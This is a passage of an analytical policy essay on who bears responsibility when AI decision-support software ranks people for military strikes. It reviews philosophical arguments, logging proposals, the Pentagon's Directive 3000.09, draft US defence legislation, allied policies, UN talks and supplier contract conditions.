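Sparrow bases his demand for a responsible person on respect for the people killed. He writes that an army that kills people without anyone accepting responsibility treats them "like vermin", and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He accepts that every war includes accidents that are nobody's fault, and objects only to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible. He compares the machines to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but can't fairly be blamed themselves.

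Human approval may still leave a gap in responsibility. Sparrow thinks a version of this gap arises when a pilot fires at an icon that an AI system has labelled hostile. Jain (2021), in *Autonomous cyber capabilities and individual criminal responsibility for war crimes*, also finds a gap when a person relies on an algorithm. On this view, an officer who approved 200 names never really decided that a teacher among them was a fighter.

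But he and his superiors did choose the program, set its cut-off, accept an error rate of 10 per cent and leave the files unopened. A commander who orders long-range artillery fire doesn't choose where each shell lands either, but he is responsible for the stray ones because he accepted the risk. Sparrow accepts this comparison for the weapons that existed when he wrote, but rejects it for weapons that truly choose their own targets. The comparison also fits a program that ranks people by their phone records. Its mistakes are more like stray shells than a child's decisions, because it has no aims of its own and people can measure its error rate.

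This reply works only if commanders know roughly how often the program is wrong. The US Air Force's experimental program, which reported high confidence even on data it usually got wrong, could have misled a careful officer. In such a case, responsibility shifts to whoever approved the program for untested conditions. If everyone did their job and the program still failed, the death may be the kind of accident that Sparrow's argument allows.

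Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose a "blank check", in which a person of sufficiently high standing accepts responsibility for whatever the machines do. This partly answers Sparrow's worry about unfairness to officers, because the person has agreed to be held responsible. But people can agree to take blame they don't deserve, and a general who had signed for every strike in a war might care little about any one of them. The proposal makes more sense if the person who signs also sets the cut-off and the pace of the strikes, and so can reduce mistakes.

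The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller doubts that the responsibility gap is unique to machines. In Bo's account of his view, soldiers already kill civilians by honest mistake without committing a crime, so a gap matters only if autonomous weapons make it larger. Bo agrees that the existing gap is real but thinks it is avoidable, because it results partly from laws aimed at intended harm and from a lack of political will. She also doubts that anyone can cleanly compare the two gaps when people and software contribute to the same mistakes. Heller is right that human review doesn't guarantee a culprit. If an analyst had opened the teacher's file and misread it in good faith, the family would still have been killed, and nobody would have committed a crime.

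### The moral crumple zone

A rule that a person must review each target can also lead investigators to blame the wrong person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses its title term for cases where the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. This protects the technological system, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

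One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level. The operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full, so they thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. The operators had made the accident worse, but other people had designed the control room, and managers had kept the reactor running for weeks despite trouble with a clogged pipe.

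An analyst is in a similar position if they see only a score, have 20 seconds for each name and have superiors shouting for more targets. In *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”*, Küsters and Conradie (2026) argue that American and Israeli oversight formally includes a human but is structured in ways that make real control unlikely.

The argument that review is worth having even if it saves no lives has a serious problem. Blaming reviewers is unfair if they lack the time or evidence to stop mistakes, and if they could have stopped them, better reviewing would have saved lives. A reviewer with real powers over a nearly faultless program could fairly answer for its rare errors, but so could a commander who chose to use the program without a reviewer.

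Small Wars Journal's *Human-in-the-Loop or Loophole?* (2026) proposes tests for whether an operator has real control. The operator must be able to explain why the system recommended a target and know which objects the system can't tell apart, such as a rifle and a shovel. They also need enough time for a legal assessment and the freedom to reject even a high-confidence recommendation.

It is fair to blame a reviewer only if they can also see the underlying evidence and its date, order a new image, and delay the strike until the image arrives. They also need protection from punishment for missing a quota. If a superior can put a rejected name back on the list, the superior has made the decision and should answer for it.

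The officer in the invented case had most of these powers. He had a week, a staff and the files, and he knew the error rate, so it is fair to blame him. Suppose the general had given him only an hour for all 200 names, or 18 seconds each, and would have replaced him if he refused. The general would then deserve most of the blame, but the officer would still deserve some, because he could have said before signing the list that he couldn't check it.

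### Whether killing on a machine's judgement violates dignity

Even if the general answers for the list, no one considered whether the teacher was a fighter. Some people think this in itself wrongs him. Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, argues that autonomous weapons fail to express respect for enemy combatants, or even express disrespect. A reply in the same journal, also called *Robots and Respect* (2016), contends that the supposed difference between these weapons and accepted ones is an illusion. Shells and mines can't judge whom they kill, and a gunner who fires at a trench doesn't consider each soldier in it. If shelling the trench is compatible with respect, it is hard to see why using a program that can distinguish some civilians from soldiers would be worse.

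Mines are a weak example for the critics, because Sparrow had already objected to anti-personnel mines in 2007 on the ground that nobody takes responsibility for whom they kill. Shells are a better example. Their victims die because of where they are, and a person has normally judged that place to be a military target, whereas the teacher died because of a conclusion about him in particular. If an army kills a man because of something it believes about him, it plausibly owes him a human check of whether that belief is true. It owes much less individual attention to a tank crew, whose status is obvious from their vehicle.

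The dignity argument therefore applies mainly to people whom software has picked out by inference, and it supports only a real examination. Glancing at a man's name for 20 seconds shows him no more respect than leaving the decision to a program. Dignity also has to be weighed against accuracy. If careful analysts would wrongly kill 30 men and a program would wrongly kill 20, having a person consider each man first would mean ten more innocent deaths, which is a lot to accept for a form of respect that the victims would probably never know about. The conflict disappears if an analyst who checks the program's names makes fewer mistakes than the program alone.

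### Records that would make responsibility traceable

Woodcock and Dorsey warn that as people and software interact in more complex ways, it becomes harder to trace what information was available and who ignored it. Bo and colleagues see an opportunity as well, because computers can log what their users do. Britain told the UN talks in 2018 that automatic recording might even improve accountability. Investigators may never learn why a model gave the teacher a high score. But most of the questions about his death concern people, and fairly ordinary records could answer them:

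| Record | What it would help to establish |
| --- | --- |
| The program's version, the teacher's score and the cut-off | Whether the program worked as it had in tests, and who set the cut-off |
| The evidence available on him, with dates | Whether a reviewer could have noticed the mistake |
| Who opened his file, and for how long | Whether anyone examined the evidence |
| Error rates and warnings sent to each commander | What each commander knew about the risk |
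| Names that reviewers rejected, and any that superiors restored | Whether reviewers were free to refuse |
| Orders about pace, quotas and staffing | Who left too little time for checking |

Rejections are better evidence of checking than viewing times. A reviewer who caught half of the mistakes on this list would reject about ten names, so if the log had no rejections, probably nobody was really checking. Viewing times are harder to interpret because ten seconds may be enough to verify a radar, and an analyst can leave a file open while doing something else. If commanders judge analysts by minutes per file, analysts may keep files open longer without checking them more carefully.

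The records also have to cover senior officers. If the system logs only the analysts' screens, investigators will find the analyst's click but not the general's order, and the log will help shift blame onto the analyst. Commanders can also gain a legal advantage by not asking how often the system is wrong. Sending them the latest measured error rate with every target list, and logging that they received it, would remove that advantage.

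Someone outside the unit should hold the logs, so that the people under investigation can't alter them. Bo and colleagues ask whether outside investigators would get the same access as the military's own, which is a difficult question. They also recommend frequent administrative investigations, which can examine breaches that aren't war crimes and failures that involve a whole organisation. One would suit the teacher's case, because it is much easier to prove that nobody opened his file than that anyone meant to kill a civilian. Investigators should also examine a random sample of strikes that nobody has complained about, since a force that opens its logs only after a scandal won't learn how many other lists its officers approved the same way.

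## What governments and armed forces require

A log showing that nobody opened a target's file is much stronger evidence against a commander if a rule required a person to open it. Few governments have published such a rule. Most published policies concern weapons that choose their own targets, and leave armed forces to decide how much human judgement is enough.

### Directive 3000.09

The main American policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012. Under the latest public version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

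Those words govern the design of the weapon, so a weapon can satisfy them even if nobody uses the opportunity for judgement. Another clause requires the people who authorise, direct or operate the weapon to act with "appropriate care" and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. Neither clause requires a person to examine each target.

The directive does not define "appropriate". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* cites a 2018 US government white paper that called it "a flexible term" because no fixed level of judgement suits every case. Some flexibility is reasonable, since a sailor facing a missile and an analyst with a year-old file on a warehouse shouldn't follow the same procedure. But a commander can afterwards describe almost any amount of judgement as appropriate.

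A Pentagon directive sorts weapons into three levels of autonomy. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* roughly matches two of them to more familiar terms. A semi-autonomous weapon has a human "in the loop", and an operator-supervised one has a human "on the loop", who watches and can intervene. The directive restricts but doesn't ban the third level, autonomous weapons without that supervision.

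Three senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before a force receives it. Testers have to show that it works as expected against an enemy who adapts. If the weapon can't finish an attack within the intended time and area, it must stop or get further input from its operator. A substantial change to its algorithms, targets or surroundings may require both approvals again. The directive waives this senior review for semi-autonomous weapons, and for supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against objects such as incoming missiles.

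### Why a target list falls outside it

All of this applies to weapons. The directive excludes systems "that are not weapon systems", along with mines, unarmed platforms and cyber capabilities.

Suppose engineers write a program that recognises missile launchers in drone video. If they install it in a drone that attacks whatever it recognises, the drone needs both rounds of approval. If they put the same program on an officer's screen, and the officer clicks "approve" two seconds after each alert, the directive covers only the missile that the officer sends, not the program. The officer's click exempts the program from the Pentagon's most demanding review process, even if the officer never rejects an alert.

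The strike on the school in Minab shows that Directive 3000.09 offers little protection against errors in a target list. People had put the building on the list, and a Tomahawk missile hit it. A missile that hits a target chosen by people counts as semi-autonomous at most, so the strike could have fully complied with the directive.

The law of war and the rules of engagement still apply to an attack that relies on decision-support software, and the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, adopted in 2020, apply to the software. The principles require staff to exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and users to have a suitable understanding of how a system works. They are broad enough to cover Maven, but they set no minimum for what a reviewer has to look at.

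A defence official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* gave a more reassuring account, saying that the department keeps a human "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and citing the directive. This overstates what the directive requires, since it provides for weapons that select targets with no operator involved, but it may accurately describe current practice. Having a human in the loop still doesn't guarantee verification, because an officer who approves a list without opening a file also counts as in the loop.

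### The revision ordered in June 2026

President Trump ordered a new version of the directive on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* gave the defence secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update it and called for annual reviews after that. The update is supposed to ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command". According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the memorandum also directs the Pentagon to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI.

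No revised directive seems to have become public, so the 2023 wording remains the best available guide. Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asking what was shaping the update, and told NOTUS that he had not heard back. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version as a Pentagon official, was less worried, telling NOTUS that he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. His point is fair for a drone that might turn on its own side, but a force has less incentive to discover that its target list contains a former clinic, because the people harmed are on the other side.

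### The defence bill for fiscal 2027

Congress could pass a law setting a requirement that the Pentagon can't change by itself. Both chambers' armed services committees have added provisions to the annual defence bill that differ in scope and detail.

The Senate committee's text largely follows a bill by the Democrats Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The Arms Control Association reports that it would require the Pentagon to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment". Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene, and take manual control if it failed. The system would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets, and the Pentagon would have to keep a database of failures and near misses. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026), the text essentially bans using AI to apply lethal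 force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". The bill as reported, the U.S. Senate's *S. 4784* (2026), has a section headed "Requirements for human oversight of use of force".

None of these powers amounts to a check of each target. An operator who watches forty drones and can stop any of them has supervised the attack, but may not have looked at the evidence for any target. The record-keeping would be more useful to investigators because it would preserve why the machine chose a building, although they would also need to know whether anyone had opened the building's file. The Pentagon's operational testing office, which would have to confirm that the systems work, faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

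The House committee's version is less detailed but covers the right software. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* quotes it as covering systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions" on the use of force, including target development and weaponeering. That clearly describes Maven. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called it a "big change". He said that many specialists check one another in conventional planning, but it is almost impossible to see how an AI system reached a recommendation. However, the House text would only require the Pentagon to write or revise guidelines for these systems, so the department could decide that a score and a click were enough verification.

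Neither version is law. By 15 October, the full House had passed its bill, but only the committee had approved one in the Senate, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). A week later, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to include strong limits. The Washington Sun reported that lawmakers were still considering other AI provisions for the bill in early December. The targeting provisions could therefore also change or be dropped.

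Several separate bills would go further. Small Wars Journal's *Gillibrand Bill Puts a Human in the Loop* (2026) explains that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill counts "lethal targeting support" among the high-consequence decisions in which AI may support human judgement but not replace it. The HALO Act would set standards for systems that identify, recommend or prioritise targets as well as those that attack them. The Debrief reports that it would also make the Pentagon name an accountable commander for any engagement that uses AI-enabled autonomous or semi-autonomous weapons. Of these proposals, only the House's Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act clearly requires a person to verify every target, except in missile defence.

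### The September hearing

On 16 September, the House's Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission held a hearing on military AI. According to the hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), the subject included decision-support systems and the "erosion of meaningful human control" over life-and-death decisions. The notice lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment and two research institutes.

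*AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. This is the weakness in the Pentagon's assurance that a human is always in the loop. However, the hearing barely tested the argument, because no witness spoke for the Pentagon. The commission that held the hearing also can't send a bill to the floor, so it could influence the defence bill only through other members of Congress.

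### The dispute over a fixed requirement

The Pentagon objects to a fixed rule partly because targets vary and partly because of speed. Republican Senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that a policy on this technology may be outdated six months after adoption, and that the United States must be able to respond to what its adversaries introduce. Retired Lieutenant General Ross Coffman told Task & Purpose that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran are trying to replace humans in these decisions. Retired Lieutenant General Bill Bender, who favours congressional oversight, expects the hard part to be loosening restrictions quickly enough as the software improves.

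The department official quoted by NOTUS also said that responsibility for the lawful use of an AI tool rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". If commanders already answer for every strike, a law that dictates their procedure may look unnecessary. The argument would be more convincing if commanders regularly had to answer for unchecked targets, but an honest mistake is usually not a crime, and the Pentagon has not published its findings on Minab.

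Supporters of legislation reply that commanders and engineers will use AI more confidently under clear rules. Coons and Reed (2026), in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act of 2026*, describe human oversight as a foundation for adoption, "not a brake", and their bill would also direct the Pentagon to use as much AI as practicable. In the press release *Ranking Members Coons, Reed introduce bill to require human safeguards* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2026), Coons said he wanted to prevent "deadly accidents or misfires", and Reed hoped the law would help set standards for other countries. Gallego worries instead that taking humans out of these decisions makes killing easier, and so makes it easier for a government to go to war.

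Americans for Responsible Innovation's *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) argues for a statute. The directive's key phrase is undefined, and the Pentagon can rewrite the directive at any time without a vote in Congress. The June memorandum makes that a practical concern. Senator Mark Kelly's amendment would write the directive's requirement for human oversight into law. The Senate committee accepted the amendment before approving the bill by 18 votes to 9.

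If Congress copied the word "appropriate" into a statute, the Pentagon could no longer delete the requirement, but it could still decide what the requirement meant. Horowitz nevertheless told NOTUS that a law on "the centrality of the human" in decisions to use force is a good example of where Congress could make a difference.

Rounds's objection is strong against rules tied to a particular technology but much weaker against a rule about evidence. A requirement that a person look at a recent image before a planned attack on a building would make as much sense with next year's model as with this year's. Congress could fix different requirements for different targets, exempting incoming missiles and setting a shorter procedure for launchers.

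Coons and Reed also partly answer Bender. Under their summary, operators would need a manual override only until a system reached "a reliability threshold comparable to manned systems", so the restriction would loosen automatically as the software improved. But nobody has published a usable error rate for human targeting, so officials would be largely free to choose the figure the machine had to match.

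### Britain, NATO and Israel

Australia's coalition partners have three different policy formulations on human involvement, according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website. Australian officers who work with American and British forces could therefore share a target list with people who follow a different standard. The Cove also offers draft procedures for individual units, because none have been released yet through the formal doctrine process.

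Britain's 2022 policy on military AI, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This can mean live supervision, or only that people set the system's limits in advance. The wording is as flexible as that of the American policy. Britain's need for faster targeting will also make its policy harder to follow. In 2025 British forces tested a prototype targeting system, ASGARD, in Estonia, and Human Rights Watch notes that the system's promoters presented it as cutting targeting time from hours or days to minutes.

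NATO's 2021 AI strategy commits members to developing and using AI with "appropriate levels of judgment and care", a phrase also used in the Pentagon's ethical principles. The strategy applies to AI in general, so it covers target lists as well as weapons. It doesn't specify what analysts must examine, and members remain responsible for their own forces.

Israel has described the most demanding procedure of the three, in which an analyst examines each target and a second officer approves it before a commander decides whether to strike. If officers followed this procedure for every name, the IDF would not attack unverified targets. But nobody outside the IDF can enforce the procedure or inspect the records, and the officers who described Lavender say the army authorised them to skip the examination.

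### Ukraine, Russia and China

Ukraine and Russia have a strong military reason to avoid a fixed requirement for human verification. Each side heavily jams the other's communications, and a drone that can recognise its target may still hit it after losing contact with its operator. Human Rights Watch lists Ukraine's Saker Scout and Russia's Lancet among the weapons that use AI in critical functions. Neither government seems to have published a rule that a person must check each target, and Russia has long argued at the UN that existing law is sufficient.

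China has supported a ban on using only a narrow class of autonomous weapons. In 2018 it told the UN talks that it supported banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it described these as having several features together, including that nobody could stop them once they had started and that they would kill regardless of the target. Few armed forces would want such a weapon. A weapon that could be switched off would fall outside the description, as would any program that only proposes targets.

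When Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November 2026, China's published account called for keeping AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Trump said only that the two sides agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement.

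The US and Chinese governments have been more precise before. In November 2024, the White House recorded in writing that Presidents Xi and Biden had affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That commitment covers one kind of decision that only a few people could make. "Involved in military decisions" could cover thousands of strikes a day, and the wording would be satisfied even if an officer spent only two seconds on each.

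### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Their expert group opened its final session on 31 August 2026 and was due to report to the convention's Review Conference in November. The group was considering a draft by the chair, known as the rolling text.

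The June version defines an autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention by its operator. Sari explains in Articles of War that negotiators dropped the word "identify" in May 2025 and restored it that December. If a weapon must perform all three functions by itself to count as autonomous, a government might escape the rules by having a person contribute a little to one of them. Sari would drop the word and treat identification as part of selection. Another paragraph closes a similar loophole by still counting a weapon as autonomous if people have chosen only the type of target or its characteristics.

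The draft requires human judgement and control at a level appropriate to the weapon and the circumstances. The weapon's critical functions must also be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Sari reads this as a condition for delegating part of the verification to a machine, because the operator must be able to anticipate how the machine will do it and account for it afterwards. The same test would be useful for target lists, and Lavender's training data, which reportedly included civil defence workers, might well have failed it.

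The rolling text's definition excludes decision-support software because a person selects the target, and Directive 3000.09 excludes it for the same reason. A force could therefore comply fully with the rolling text while its officers approved every name on a list without reading them.

Several delegations have complained that "appropriate" human control is vague. Sari would rather leave the term open and let each state work out the detail than have negotiators rush to adopt a poor definition. His concern is reasonable, since a bad definition could last for decades. But his approach would let the states with the most to gain from a weak standard write their own.

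The talks also work by consensus, so one government can block a result. Even a successful Review Conference could not have created a duty by itself, because governments would still have to adopt a new protocol and then ratify it.

### The talks on other military AI

A separate, newer UN process covers decision-support systems, which the weapons talks leave out. Governments, companies and campaigners discussed these systems in Geneva in June 2026, during informal exchanges on military AI held under General Assembly resolution 80/58. The exchanges could not impose obligations.

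Human Rights Watch called for a moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions. It also recommended that states explain in their doctrine how they will maintain the standard of civilian protection when they use AI, share good practice on testing, audits and reviews after attacks, and disclose what part AI plays in their use of force. States that credit these systems with their pace in recent wars are unlikely to accept the moratorium. Publishing a doctrine is a smaller request and would still be valuable, because outsiders could compare what a force promised with what it did.

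One of its conditions for ending the moratorium is that life-and-death decisions are not "de facto automated". This comes closer to the problem in Gaza than most of the official texts do, because it covers a process in which a person formally decides but the machine's output determines the decision. The condition would be hard to enforce without a way to measure when this has happened. Possible measures could include how often reviewers reject the machine's targets and how often they catch errors planted to test them.

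Governments have also made voluntary commitments, including a US-led political declaration on responsible military AI that covers decision-support systems. Human Rights Watch criticises these commitments for "high-level and abstract language", which it thinks could obscure states' existing duties. The commitments may help officers argue for better procedures, but they don't mention checks, so an officer who skips one doesn't violate them.

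### Conditions set by AI suppliers

A company that supplies a model can restrict its use by contract. Anthropic tried this in early 2026, when it refused changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. Hegseth had instructed the Pentagon in January to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use". The Arms Control Association describes the Pentagon's response to Anthropic as coercive and unprecedented.

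The refusal affected weapons that would act without a person, but it didn't require anyone to verify a target that Claude had ranked in Maven. Commanders could use the model to list radar stations and approve the list unread without violating either of Anthropic's restrictions. A supplier would also struggle to enforce a stricter condition, since it normally can't see what an officer on a classified network looked at before approving a strike.

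The government has since made such conditions riskier for companies. Nguyen and Horowitz point out in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that the June memorandum requires agencies to end contracts with suppliers that repeatedly limit government use. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* that the memorandum also has terms on suppliers disabling, degrading or materially modifying a system.

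There is a decent argument for the "any lawful use" policy. An elected government, unlike a software company, answers to voters for its wars, and a commander can't depend on a tool that its maker might switch off. But the policy leaves the law as the only limit on use, and the law has no definite rule on who must look at the evidence for a target. Suppliers could still help through design without restricting the government's use, for example by displaying the date of the newest image beside every nominated target.

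### The texts compared

| Text | Systems covered | Must a person review each target? | What the reviewer must do | Who enforces it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Directive 3000.09 (2023 version) | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | No | Exercise "appropriate" judgement | The Pentagon |
| Senate committee's draft defence bill | Autonomous weapons and military AI | No | Supervise the system and be able to stop it | The Pentagon, with reports to Congress |
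| House committee's draft defence bill | Also AI that recommends or influences the use of force | Left to the Pentagon | Left to the Pentagon | The Pentagon |
| Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act (proposed) | Autonomous and AI-enabled systems, except missile defence | Yes | Check the target against a source that is not exclusively AI-generated | The Pentagon, with reports to Congress |
| British policy | Weapons that identify, select and attack targets | No | Depends on the context | The Ministry of Defence |
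| NATO's AI strategy | All military AI | No | Use "appropriate" judgement and care | Each member state |
| IDF's stated procedure | Software that suggests targets | Yes | Examine the basis for the suggestion | The IDF |
| UN rolling text (draft) | Autonomous weapons | No | Exercise control suited to the context | Each state, if it became binding |
| Bessent's account of the Shenzhen talks | Military decisions made with AI | Not specified | Be "involved" | Nobody |
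| Anthropic's conditions | Its own models, in fully autonomous weapons | No | Not specified | Anthropic, by refusing the contract |

Only two of these texts would require a person to check every target, and both would have allowed an analyst to rely on the old database entry for the school in Minab. Catching the mistake would have required a rule on how recent the evidence must be, and none of the ten texts has one.
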